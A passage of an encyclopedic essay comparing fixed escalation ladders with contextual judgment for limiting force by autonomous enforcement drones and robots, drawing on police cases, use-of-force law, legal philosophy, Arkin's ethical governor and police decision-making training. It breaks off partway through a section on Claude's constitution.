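# Fixed Escalation Policies or Contextual Judgment in Autonomous Enforcement Systems

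## What autonomous enforcement systems are, and what the dispute is about

An enforcement system is a machine or program that makes people comply with a rule by warning, penalty, restraint or physical force. It is autonomous to the extent that it does this without a person directing each step. A speed camera whose software mails fines is an enforcement system, and so is a drone that orders trespassers to leave and can pepper-spray those who stay. Public agencies have run automatic cameras for decades. Armed drones are much newer, and the first American high school to install them did so in 2026.

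The dispute is about how to limit what such systems do to people. One proposal is an escalation ladder, a fixed and ranked list of responses, each permitted or required when a person shows a given level of resistance. Police departments have long written ladders for their human officers. The rival proposal is contextual judgment, which means choosing a response by weighing all the circumstances. A trained officer can do that, and perhaps a learned model can too (an AI system whose behavior comes from training on data and feedback rather than from a hand-written rule for each choice). Some people would combine the two and allow judgment within a few hard limits. Others would not give machines any means of using force.

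### Who makes the decision

"Autonomous" is a slippery word here, because a machine can do a great deal by itself and still leave the act that lands on a person (the fine, the spray, the blow) to somebody else. For that act there are four degrees of autonomy:

- A person decides. An officer or remote pilot watches the scene, picks the response and triggers it, and the machine only carries it out.
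- A person approves. Software picks out a target or proposes a response, then waits for somebody to agree.
- A person can only stop it. Software acts on its own selection unless somebody steps in quickly enough.
- No person is involved. Software detects the breach, selects the response and carries it out, and a human being looks at the case afterwards, if at all.

Military writers say a human is "in the loop" when a person decides or approves, "on the loop" when a person can only intervene, and "out of the loop" when no person is involved. These categories are less distinct than the terms suggest. An operator who has two seconds to approve each proposal, from software that has been right the last hundred times, approves mostly in name. The same machine can also operate under different degrees of human control for different tasks. A patrol car may steer itself through traffic while an officer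 makes every decision to stop or arrest someone.

### What exists now

In most of the armed systems that American police and schools have used or planned, a person decides whether to use force. The best-known and clearest example is from Dallas, where a sniper killed five police officers and injured nine other people on July 7, 2016. After negotiations failed, police drove a bomb-disposal robot carrying a pound of C-4 explosive to the other side of a wall from him and detonated the explosive. *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022) reports that he was the first suspect American police had killed with a robot. The robot, a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1, did not select its target; the Congressional Research Service (2016) described it as a remote-controlled vehicle with a camera and a lifting arm. According to Atlanta Black Star's *No Charges for Officers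 Involved In Death of Dallas Sniper*, the police chief, David Brown, said that he had made the decision himself, and a grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

Brown also said that his officers had improvised the idea in 15 or 20 minutes. The department later released 12 pages of training material on the robot. According to MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot*, nothing in them indicated that anyone had thought of arming it before. So the killing in Dallas was almost entirely a matter of human contextual judgment, with no sign of a written rule for the improvised weapon.

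San Francisco tried to write a rule in advance for when police could use robots to kill. A new California law required police to inventory their military-grade equipment and seek public approval for its use, and on November 29, 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use remote-controlled robots with explosives when lives were at stake and no alternative was available. The police chief called this "a last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). A week later, after protests, the supervisors banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to committee, Fortune (2022) reported. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has since objected that a ban on deadly force alone would still allow pepper spray, rubber bullets and shock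 weapons.

Axon, which makes the Taser electric-shock weapon, wanted to put one on a drone. Its outside ethics board considered a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun, and voted 8–4 against it. Then a gunman killed 19 students and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, and on June 2 Axon announced a far bigger plan. It would station Taser drones in schools and other public places ahead of time, and AI-powered camera surveillance would activate them. Nine board members resigned on June 6 and gave their reasons in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) reported that Axon paused the project the same day.

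Under that plan, surveillance would be automatic, but an authorized human operator would make every decision to use force and take legal and moral responsibility for it, according to the announcement as Government Fleet carried it. In 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can emit a noise as loud as a semiautomatic rifle. Former board members told The Markup (2023) that they were worried about Axon's plans for weaponized drones. *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (Roebuck, 2026) reports a $1.2 billion deal in November 2026 that will make Axon the only seller of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada.

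The school pilot programs of fall 2026 are the nearest thing to Axon's abandoned idea. An Austin company, called both Campus Guardian Angel and Mithril Defense in the press, keeps small drones in boxes around a school. When a teacher presses a panic button or uses an app, professional pilots in Austin fly the drones through the corridors by video feed, aiming to reach an attacker within 15 seconds. The drones carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and they can ram a person at about 60 miles an hour. At least nine schools were to get them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026): three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. Blad's *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (2026) reports that the first was Deltona High School in Florida, which had about 1,700 students and a plan for 39 drones. Pilots have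 flown the drones in many drills and demonstrations, but as of July 2026 they had never used them against a real attacker.

Unarmed machines are moving toward autonomy faster. *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (Wardwell and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the police department in Raleigh, North Carolina, is exploring driverless patrol cars that would follow preset downtown routes and stream live video to its crime center. The proposal combines autonomous driving with ordinary surveillance and leaves enforcement to people.

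Automated systems already impose fines and debts with no person involved. Some traffic authorities use software that reads a license plate, matches it to an owner and issues the fine before anyone has looked at the picture. In welfare, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used automated income averaging from 2016 to 2019 to claim debts from benefit recipients, many of whom owed nothing.

People still make the decisions about physical force, and the penalties that software chooses are usually financial. Nobody therefore has a body of field data on software that selects among levels of physical force against members of the public. The evidence has to come from related cases, mainly programs that issue penalties and human officers working under different policies, and how much of it applies to an armed machine has to be judged case by case.

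### The force continuum and its two readings

A force continuum is the escalation ladder found in many police use-of-force policies. Departments disagree about the number of rungs, and especially about where pepper spray and shock weapons belong. A simplified version looks like this:

| What the person does | Matching response |
|---|---|
| Complies | Officer's presence, ordinary talk |
| Ignores orders or goes limp (passive resistance) | Firm orders, a guiding hand |
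| Pulls away, struggles or runs (active resistance) | Holds, pepper spray |
| Attacks someone | Strikes, baton, electric-shock weapon |
| Threatens someone's life | Firearm |

Pepper spray, batons and shock weapons count as less-lethal force, meaning force not intended to kill. (They sometimes do kill, which is why the older term "non-lethal" has fallen out of favor, except in sales material.)

Such a table can be read in two ways, and people who argue about continua often have different readings in mind. On the first reading, the right-hand column is a ceiling on the force an officer may use against each kind of behavior, and less is always allowed. If a suspect pulls away, the officer may spray him, or may let go, step back and keep talking, but may not use the baton. On the second reading, the table is a script to follow step by step. The officer gives an order, then takes hold, then sprays,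 then strikes, moving on each time the last step fails.

Let *r* be the person's level of resistance and *c*(*r*) the response beside it in the table. A ceiling requires every use of force *f* to satisfy *f* ≤ *c*(*r*). A script requires the officer to carry out step *n*, wait, and move to step *n* + 1 if the person has not complied. Under a ceiling, the permitted force rises only if the person's behavior changes. A man who ignores orders for an hour is still resisting passively, so the limit stays the same. Under a script, his continued refusal is enough to raise the force one step at a time, though he has done nothing new. A script can also call for too little force, since it requires an officer facing a drawn gun to start with a polite request.

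Human officers can manage with an ambiguous policy, but programmers have to choose one reading, because they must write either the condition or the counter.

The school drones follow something close to a script. According to The Washington Times (2025), the company's protocol has the pilot first order the attacker over a loudspeaker to drop the gun. If the attacker does not comply, the response escalates to sirens, pepper balls, flash-bang grenades, and finally a drone flown into the attacker hard enough to knock him down. Someone must still judge that the situation warrants the protocol at all, and only a sworn school district officer may authorize any force. The company's chief executive, Justin Marston, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could step in if a student pulled a knife. The details of the protocol would matter much more in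 the knife case than against someone already shooting, where a script does little harm because the bottom row of the table, for threats to life, applies from the first second.

### Graham v. Connor and the reasonable officer

The Supreme Court does not read the US Constitution as requiring a fixed sequence of escalating steps for police use of force. The governing case, *Graham v. Connor* (1989), involved a man whose illness looked like misconduct.

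In November 1984 Dethorne Graham, a diabetic in Charlotte, North Carolina, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a convenience store for orange juice. He saw a long line at the counter, hurried out and got back into the car. A police officer named Connor had watched him rush in and out, thought it suspicious and stopped the car. The friend explained about the diabetes. Connor told them both to wait while he found out what had happened at the store. Graham got out, ran around the car twice, sat down on the curb and briefly passed out. Other officers arrived and assumed he was drunk. They handcuffed him, shoved his face against the hood of the car, threw him headfirst into a patrol car and refused to let him have orange juice that another friend had brought. Connor then learned that nothing had happened at the store, and the police drove Graham home. He had a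 broken foot, cut wrists, a bruised forehead and an injured shoulder.

Graham sued. The Supreme Court held that courts must judge force during an arrest or stop by objective reasonableness, meaning what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, given what the officers knew at that moment. Neither the officers' motives nor hindsight counts. The Court named three factors to weigh: how serious the suspected crime is, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat to the officers or to others, and whether he is actively resisting or trying to flee. It did not rank them, and it wrote that the test is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application." It did not decide whether the police had treated Graham unreasonably, and sent that question back to the lower courts.

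Lawyers would call this a standard rather than a rule. A rule fixes the answer in advance ("no force against passive resistance"), while a standard ("reasonable force") leaves it to be decided case by case. Policing usually uses both. *Graham* sets the legal minimum, a constitutional standard that courts apply after the event, and departments may give their officers stricter rules beforehand.

The test is awkward to apply to machines. The Court reasoned partly from sympathy for officers who must make split-second judgments in tense and dangerous circumstances, and the threat factor counts danger to the officers themselves. A man who throws a bottle at a drone may damage equipment but doesn't endanger an officer, so the case for hurting him must rest almost entirely on the risk to other people. A pilot in another state is not "on the scene" in the ordinary sense, and when software chooses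 the response, there is no officer whose perspective a court could adopt. The Supreme Court has not ruled on these questions.

### What "better constrained" could mean

People who argue that escalation ladders or judgment "work better" are often measuring different things. The simplest measure is whether there are fewer or milder uses of force. Another is proportion, meaning whether the force matched the resistance. Other researchers count injuries, both to officers and to the people they confront. For machines, mistaken targets should be counted separately. Hospital records also don't show whether people can predict what the system will do to them, or whether they can challenge a decision afterwards and get an answer.

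A system can meet one of these aims and fail another. An agency that switches from wrestling people to spraying them may record just as many uses of force but send fewer people to the hospital. In Uvalde, officers waited more than an hour before entering the classroom, so a count of police force alone would make that hour look like a success. Speed conflicts with accuracy. The school drones are supposed to reach an attacker in 15 seconds, and Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer he feared that a pilot deciding in a split second might go after a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the gunman. Predictability conflicts with proportion, because a response that everyone can foresee takes no account of what is unusual about a case.

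The choice of measures can determine whether a system is judged a success before any data come in. Florida plans to judge its school drone pilot programs by the number of violent incidents, response times, and surveys asking whether parents, students and staff feel safer. A drone that reached a teenager in 12 seconds would improve the response-time figure even if it was the wrong teenager.

### The rail-yard case

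A hypothetical case illustrates the disagreement. A patrol drone equipped with a loudspeaker, a lamp and pepper spray guards a rail yard that is closed for the night. It finds a man standing between the tracks and orders him to leave. He is deaf, and he neither moves nor answers, even when the drone repeats the order with its lamp on him. The phone in his hand is visible only as a small, dark object.

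The table above classifies ignoring orders as passive resistance. If the table sets the maximum response, the drone may only speak to the man and shine its light on him, unless its software classifies the dark object as a weapon, which would move him several rows at once. If the table instead prescribes a sequence of steps, each order he fails to hear brings the drone closer to using the spray. The *Graham* factors mostly favor restraint, since trespassing is a minor offense and he is neither fighting nor running, but the threat factor depends on what the dark object is. Putting a remote pilot in charge helps less than one might hope, because the drone's video and microphone can't pick up that the man is deaf.

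## The case for fixed escalation policies

People can't reason with the drone in the rail yard, and on most nights nobody will be watching it. Defenders of fixed escalation policies consider this normal for enforcement machines. They conclude that people should decide before the drone takes off how much force it may use, and set this out in a table that anybody can read.

### Settling the answer in advance

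The plainest advantage is warning. Someone organizing a sit-in can read the table and tell the protesters that going limp will bring a guiding hand at most, while pulling away may bring pepper spray. The phrase "reasonable force" gives her nothing so definite to pass on. (Few trespassers will have studied the policy, of course. For them the warning has to come from a sign on the fence or from the drone's loudspeaker.)

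A shared table also makes every unit treat like cases alike. Two officers can see the same struggle differently, and one officer can see it differently at the end of a double shift, but every drone using the table has the same limit for the same conduct. Copies of a single learned model would also be uniform, up to a point. But they might respond differently to two scenes that look alike to a person, and nobody could have said beforehand where the response would change.

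The facts of *Graham v. Connor* give this argument some support. Graham had already passed out when the officers used force on him, so a ceiling like the one in the simplified table would have allowed a guiding hand at most. The officers used contextual judgment and mistakenly concluded that he was drunk.

Deciding in advance requires somebody to think through cases that may never happen. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analyzed when that work is worthwhile. A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers must find the answers before anyone acts. A standard takes more work to use, because each person has to guess what it requires and each court has to work it out afterwards. Whether a rule is worth the extra work therefore depends largely on how often the same kind of case comes up.

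In a simplified model, a rule takes *F* hours to research and write and *a* hours to apply to each case, while a standard takes almost no time to write but *s* hours to apply to each case. The rule takes less total time once the number of cases exceeds *F* / (*s* − *a*). If a hypothetical police department spends 1,000 hours on a table, and reviewing an incident takes half an hour with the table and three hours without it, the table saves time overall after 400 incidents.

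By this reasoning, a fixed escalation ladder is better suited to trespass and ignored orders, which a patrol drone would encounter constantly, than to school shootings, which are rare and vary widely. Learned models complicate this argument because they can assess one more case at almost no cost, but it is still expensive to have people check each decision and hear complaints from those affected.

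Kaplow also distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is, so a rule fixed in advance can still be complicated. An officer under pressure can remember an escalation table of about five rows. Software could apply a table of five thousand rows, though no protester could learn one that long.

### Debate, testing and proof

A fixed escalation table is written down, so people can contest it before it hurts anyone. San Francisco's supervisors reversed their policy on lethal robots before police had used a robot under it. In *Democratic Policing*, Friedman and Ponomarenko (2015) complained that American police departments rarely publish or publicly debate their internal rules, and argued that practices such as the use of Tasers need authority from a legislature or a public rulemaking process. Several police leaders signed the Policing Project's *Statement on the Principles of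 Democratic Policing*, which favors transparent policies, adopted in advance and with public input, wherever possible.

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, makes a related point about chatbots in a personal essay, *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026). Barak argues that people can debate a rule and decide on it, and then everyone follows it, including those who disagreed. Barak would still have models use common sense in situations nobody foresaw, but to interpret people's rules rather than invent their own. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its published rules for models as a public reference point that outsiders can criticize and help improve. A city council could similarly improve a force ladder by amending a row, which would be much easier than changing a tendency that a model picked up in training.

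Engineers can also test a finished table on every combination of inputs before a drone flies. Five levels of resistance and six possible responses make thirty pairs, and a short program can confirm that the software blocks each forbidden one. After an incident, an auditor needs only the logged level of resistance and the logged response. If the log pairs pepper spray with "passive resistance," the drone breached the policy, and no expert witness has to explain what response would have been reasonable.

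Finally, persuasion has no effect on a fixed table. An officer may give way to charm or lose his temper at an insult, and a learned model that takes in speech might respond to a clever story. A table doesn't use speech as an input, so a person can move the limit only by changing what the sensors register, for example by pretending to surrender. The drawback is that true explanations have no effect either. In Graham v. Connor, Graham's friend told Connor about the diabetes, which a table could not have taken into account.

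### Why follow a rule that gives the wrong answer

Any escalation ladder will sometimes produce a worse response than a thoughtful person would have chosen. In *Playing by the Rules*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) offered the best-known explanation of why one might follow it anyway. He treated a rule as an entrenched generalization. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to promote responsible driving, but it keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. The age limit is a rule, rather than a rule of thumb, to the extent that officials follow it even where it serves its purpose badly, as with a careful fifteen-year-old.

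Schauer argues in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) that the power to make exceptions produces mistakes of its own. If strict obedience to a rule leads to six wrong decisions in a thousand, and officials who may depart from it make ten, then allowing exceptions in order to fix one of the six makes the overall result worse. Schauer would also multiply the frequency of mistakes by the harm they do. Six mistakes are worse than ten if each of the six does more than about 1.7 times as much damage as each of the ten. For a force ladder, one would have to weigh the needless injuries that the limit prevents against the injuries to people whom the limit was too low to protect.

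Schauer also considers a police officer who is convinced that it would be best to tap a dangerous person's phone without the required court order. Even if she is right, and even if she ought to act on her own best judgment, it doesn't follow that the system's designer should leave her free to do so, because the designer can expect other officers to be just as confident and wrong. Schauer calls this the asymmetry of authority.

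With human officers, the designer then has a problem, because people dislike punishing someone whose disobedience turned out well. Programmers can avoid this problem by leaving the exception out of the code, so in that respect the argument fits machines better than police. But Schauer didn't think that rules are always better. The choice depends on who would otherwise decide and how often they would be wrong. For human officers, the relevant evidence comes from outcome studies of force policies.

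### The judgment inside the formula

One of Schauer's examples of a rule-bound official is a police officer who may ticket drivers only for going faster than 55 miles an hour. She has no say over which speed is unlawful, but she still has to find out how fast the car was going. A machine that follows a force ladder has the same sort of task, except that it has to assess resistance, which is much harder to measure than speed.

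The rows of the simplified table can be numbered from 1 (complies) to 5 (threatens someone's life). To apply the ceiling, *f* ≤ *c*(*r*), software needs a value for *r*, the person's level of resistance. It can't look up the true level, so the *r* in its code is an estimate based on video, sound and perhaps a heat sensor.

Suppose a woman stiffens with fright when a drone comes close. Her true resistance level is 2 at most, but if the software classifies the movement as struggling, it sets *r* to 3, and the same policy then permits pepper spray. The log will contain no breach, because the recorded force is within the limit for the recorded resistance. The city council voted on the table but did not debate how far an arm must move to count as a struggle. Engineers or the training data determined that threshold.

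So a ladder still requires a good deal of judgment to estimate *r*. Defenders of ladders can admit this and reply that one narrow classification is far easier to test than an open decision. A tester could collect 10,000 recordings of encounters, have several people label the resistance in each, and count how often the software agrees. The results would fit in a five-by-five grid. The dangerous cells are those where the software assigned a higher level than the people did, and a city could set a maximum error rate for each. It could also require the software to use the lower level whenever it is unsure. To test an open decision in the same way, the testers would first have to agree on the right response to every scene, taking every relevant factor into account.

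I think this is the defenders' best reply.

Testing on recordings still has limits. People also disagree about labels, since someone who jerks an arm out of a grip may be defiant or in pain. Rare mistakes take large samples to find. If the software makes no errors in 3,000 independent trials, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The recordings must also include enough people who are deaf, drunk or having a seizure, because an average over everyone else reveals little about how the software performs on them.

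### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and several colleagues built an engineering version of the idea in the late 2000s, with money from the US Army. Their "ethical governor" is software that sits between the part of a military robot that chooses actions and the part that carries them out. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine within safe bounds. It works like this:

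1. The robot's controller proposes a lethal action, such as firing on a group of soldiers.
2. The governor converts sensor data and mission information into logical statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone or that it is near a medical facility.
3. It retrieves the active constraints. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement for the mission, while obligations come from the rules of engagement alone.
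4. It checks the prohibitions. One of them applies if the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. A single match blocks the attack.
5. It checks the obligations. Unless at least one of them calls for lethal force, the governor blocks the attack here too.
6. It searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to bystanders and buildings. If the harm is still too great for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.
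7. It either lets the action through or suppresses it, and in the second case it reports the reason so that the robot or its commander can replan.

The search for a weapon has its own limit on collateral damage. A small table sets the most that the governor can allow at each of five levels of military necessity, from none at the lowest level to high at the top. The researchers made up the values for the demonstration.

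They tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, the aircraft detected enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The controller proposed to fire, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. A coded obligation required attacks on convoys, so the governor searched for a place to release a 500-pound bomb. It found one that spared both buildings, though the bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi.

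The researchers assumed that the hardest part, accurate identification, would eventually be possible. In their design, the robot's perception system attaches a degree of certainty to each label, such as "combatant" or "noncombatant," and the governor compares that certainty with a threshold people set before the mission. The researchers had not yet chosen the methods for updating a label with outside intelligence. The simulations therefore showed that software can apply coded limits to labels it is given, but they did not test whether a robot would get the labels right, which is again the problem of estimating *r*.

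The design also lets an operator switch off each constraint by overriding its active flag, although changes to the stored laws of war need permission from two people. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a prototype "responsibility advisor" for such weapons and discuss what operator overrides would entail. An override can correct for a bad rule, but it also weakens the claim that nobody can argue their way past a fixed policy, because someone can persuade the operator to override it.

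A police version of Arkin's rules could keep the prohibitions and drop the obligations. An obligation such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged" requires a machine to use force when no prohibition applies, and "spray anyone who ignores three orders" would do the same against a trespasser. But the obligations also limit force, because Arkin's robot may not attack without one. A police drone would need another condition for using force, such as an attack on a person.

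### Limits from self-defense law

Self-defense law is another possible source of limits, and a more relevant one for machines that move among civilians. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) describes each situation by the threat, the protector and the person or thing being protected. It concentrates on cases where the robot is the threat and a person acts in self-defense. In one hypothetical case, a robot follows a lone walker at night at a considerate distance, then speeds up to pass. The walker could reasonably fear an attack and hit the robot.

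The paper gives designers recommendations, not an algorithm, and leaves robots that protect people to future work. American self-defense law wouldn't fit neatly into a table anyway, because it requires a reasonable belief in imminent physical harm and a proportional response, which are standards rather than rules. But Zhu and colleagues stress that a robot is property and has no right of self-preservation like a human being's. A programmer could add this to a ladder as a rule that damage to the machine never raises *r*. Without that rule, a frightened person who swats at a drone might count as an attacker, even if the law allowed the swat.

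### The rail yard under both readings

Suppose the drone in the rail yard follows a script. It orders the man to leave, waits 20 seconds, repeats the order with its lamp on him, waits another 20 seconds, sounds a siren, waits again, and sprays him one minute after the first order. The man hears none of it and stays where he is. His level of resistance stays at 2, and the drone uses more force only because the script has moved to its next step.

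Under the ceiling, *r* stays at 2 and the limit stays at voice and lamp. The drone can call for a person, and the railway can hold its trains, but the drone may not spray. This has a cost, because the man stays on the tracks until somebody comes. (It is hard to see how pepper spray in the eyes would help him off them.)

If the software mistakes his phone for a gun pointed at someone, *r* jumps to 5 and the table permits everything the drone carries. Even then, the ceiling doesn't require the drone to spray, since using no force also satisfies *f* ≤ *c*(5). A drone could obey the ceiling by always using the maximum permitted force or by never using any, so somebody still has to decide how it chooses among the permitted responses.

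## The case for contextual judgment

A ceiling limits what a rail-yard drone may do to a man on the tracks, but the drone still has to choose a response within that limit. Advocates of contextual judgment think this choice matters more than the limit. Many also doubt that anyone can set the right limit in advance.

### The open edge of rules

H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have a core of settled meaning and an edge where competent speakers disagree. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, and rereading the word "vehicle" doesn't settle the question. Hart called this feature of rules their open texture.

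Hart thought that no drafter could write a rule without unclear cases. Drafters can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they failed to imagine. Whoever banned vehicles from the park wanted quiet, but may never have weighed it against a child's fun in a toy car. Defining "vehicle" would only add more general words, which have unclear cases too.

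The rule "No force against passive resistance" has the same problem. It clearly covers a protester who goes limp on the courthouse steps, but it is unclear whether it covers a woman who keeps still while gripping a railing, or a row of people with linked arms.

A judge faced with the toy car can see that the rule doesn't settle the case. Software that sorts behavior into five rows will put every case into one of them. It can report low confidence, but that measures doubt about which row fits, and sometimes none does. A classifier might report 98 percent confidence that a man having a seizure is struggling, because the movements look the same.

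Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, makes a similar point about machines. Courts have no list of what a reasonable person would do in every situation, because nobody could write one in advance. Rane proposes reasonable behavior as a technical goal for AI research and would consider the type of mistakes a system makes as well as the number, including whether a person could understand a mistake and work around it. Most people can guess that a guard might mistake a phone for a gun in the dark and can keep their hands in view, but they can't anticipate that a classifier will make an error because of a striped jacket.

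Hart still thought that most cases fell within a rule's core, and that every legal system has to balance certainty against the need to leave some questions for officials to settle later. His argument supports leaving room for judgment in borderline cases, but it doesn't show that an escalation table fails with ordinary trespassers.

### Too much force and too little

A table can also go wrong in cases it covers clearly. The simplified force continuum permits holds and pepper spray against anyone who pulls away. That row covers both a burglar wrenching himself free and an 80-year-old with dementia who pulls her arm back from a stranger, and the limit is much too high for her. Other limits can be too low. If a man goes limp in front of a moving train, the table allows only a guiding hand, though most people would want a guard to drag him clear.

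The obvious repair is to add rows, and the *National Consensus Policy and Discussion Paper on Use of Force* (2020) gives an idea of how many. Eleven American police leadership and labor organizations, including the International Association of Chiefs of Police and the Fraternal Order of Police, wrote it as a template for departments. It lists about thirteen circumstances, depending on how one counts, that may bear on force, including how much time the officer has, the relative size and strength of the two people, how many people are on each side, signs of mental illness or drinking, the lighting and terrain, and whether a weapon is within reach. If each of the thirteen could take only two values, there would be 2¹³, or 8,192, combinations.

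People would have to write that table. They could group the combinations that deserve the same answer, and they would then be judging in advance which facts matter.

The eleven organizations say that the use of a continuum is "strongly discouraged," but for another reason. Readers often take a continuum as a script that requires an officer facing a deadly threat to try lesser options before drawing a gun. The organizations prefer models that let officers go directly to whatever level of force the law allows.

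That objection doesn't apply to a ceiling on force, and the same paper tells departments to define their levels of force whether or not they use a continuum. Some of its reasons also don't apply to machines. The organizations want a policy short enough for officers to remember, which software doesn't need. They also worry that officers who hesitate will get hurt, but a drone that hesitates risks only itself unless somebody else is in danger.

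### Danger that officers create

In *Evaluating Police Uses of Force* (2020), Seth Stoughton, Jeffrey Noble and Geoffrey Alpert look further back in the encounter, because an officer's own tactics can produce the threat that later seems to justify force. They call this officer-created jeopardy. A common example is an officer who steps in front of a car and then shoots the driver because the car is coming at him. Looking only at the final second, he had to defend his life, but he could have avoided the danger by staying on the curb ten seconds earlier.

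*Barnes v. Felix* (2025) shows that the judgment of a use of force can depend on where the review starts. In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over toll violations. When Barnes's car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and fired twice, killing Barnes. About two seconds passed between the jump and the first shot, and the lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car. The Supreme Court unanimously told them to consider the earlier events as well, but it didn't decide how much weight to give an officer's own part in creating the danger.

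Under the simplified table, a driver pulling away from a traffic stop is actively resisting, which permits holds and pepper spray. If an officer jumps onto the car and hangs from the door, the same movement of the car threatens a life, which moves the driver up two rows and permits a firearm.

At each moment *t*, the ceiling limits force to *f*ₜ ≤ *c*(*r*ₜ), where *r*ₜ is the person's resistance. But that resistance depends partly on what the officer did earlier, so the officer can comply at every step and still end up using force that a slower approach would have avoided. For example, a drone that dives to within a meter of someone's face may provoke the flailing arm that its software then classifies as an attack.

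Defenders of ladders can respond by writing rules for the approach too. A city could forbid its drones to come within five meters of a person who isn't threatening anyone. Such a rule suits drones because they can back off without exposing anyone to a knife. It would still fail in unusual cases, such as when a person can't read a message on the drone's screen unless it comes closer. Courts applying a standard can also make the same error that a ladder can produce. The lower courts in *Barnes* were judging reasonableness when they ignored everything before the last two seconds.

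### Judgment as a procedure

Police trainers have turned judgment into a sequence of questions. The *Critical Decision-Making Model* (2018) is a lesson plan for patrol officers from the Police Executive Research Forum, an American research and policy organization for police leaders. It is central to a wider training program called ICAT, which more than 800 agencies have received, according to the *ICAT Presentation* (2026) to Vermont's legislature.

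At the center of the model are police ethics, the agency's values, proportionality and the sanctity of human life. An officer may take no action that conflicts with them. Around this core run five steps:

1. Collect information. On the way to a call, the officer asks what she knows about the person and the place, what else she needs to know, and what similar calls have taught her. She tries to turn assumptions into facts, and keeps doing so until the report is written.
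2. Assess the situation, threats and risks. Does she have to act immediately? If so, she runs through the remaining steps in seconds. If not, she considers the person's means, ability, opportunity and intent. A risk that isn't high counts as unknown, never automatically as low.
3. Consider police powers and agency policy. She checks what authority she has, whether this is a police matter at all, and whether her department has stricter rules than the law.
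4. Identify options and choose one. Waiting is an option, and so is moving back. The choice has to pass a test of proportionality with three questions. Is this level of force necessary to deal with the threat and safely achieve a lawful aim? Would something less injurious work as safely? Would the agency and the public see it as appropriate to the threat?
5. Act, review and reassess. If the problem remains, she begins again with whatever she has learned. Trainers call this "spinning the model."

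The lesson plan applies the first step to a 2013 call in Coeur d'Alene, Idaho, in which police killed a man. A woman outside the house told officers that he had a knife and might hurt himself. Instructors stop the video there and ask trainees what else the officer should have found out and whether he had time to ask. According to later news reports, the man was generally soft-spoken, was afraid of going back to jail for drunk driving, and had shown the knife in a nonthreatening way.

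A second video shows Josh Hilling, an officer in Glendale, Ohio, who stopped a man walking beside an interstate highway in March 2016. The man pulled a knife at close range. Hilling pushed him away and shot him once, but the man stayed on his feet, kept the knife and repeatedly asked Hilling to kill him. Hilling backed away. He had seen that the man was moving slowly, that distance would give him time, and that people were in cars behind the man. More officers arrived and stopped the traffic. After several minutes the man tired, and an officer brought him down with a Taser.

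A ceiling would probably have permitted a second shot for much of that time, since a man with a knife was threatening lives. The officers used less force than that because they paid attention to his wound, the traffic and the growing distance. The incident is a teaching example, but it is not evidence that the training works. Hilling first saw the model months afterwards. At one point he told the other officers to shoot because he was afraid that the man was getting too close to drivers. They had a different view of the scene and did not shoot.

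The American model is largely based on the College of Policing's *National decision model*, the official British framework. The British model has the same five stages and counts the code of ethics at its center as a sixth element. British police use it for emergencies, planned operations and budgets. In November 2015 the Police Executive Research Forum took officials from 23 American agencies to Scotland, where most officers don't carry guns, to see it in use.

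The British version includes the question "What is causing the situation?" An escalation ladder has no way to use the answer. The College of Policing also allows officers to act outside policy if they have a good rationale, a freedom that Schauer would often withhold.

Neither model fully abandons the ladder. An appendix to the American lesson plan sorts behavior into six categories, from compliance to serious or aggravated resistance, much like the left-hand column of a force continuum. The category helps determine the response, along with everything else the officer has learned.

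### Claude's constitution

The best-developed argument for letting a machine use judgment comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behavior the company intends Claude to have. It credits rules with much the same advantages as defenders of fixed escalation do, including predictability and resistance to manipulation. But it argues that some situations fall outside what the rules' writers foresaw, and that following the rules rigidly in those situations can defeat their purpose. Apart from a few absolute prohibitions, Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgment.

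One reason to rely on contextual judgment is Claude's ability. People trust experienced professionals to work without a rigid checklist, and Askell and colleagues want to extend similar trust to a highly capable model that understands the relevant considerations.

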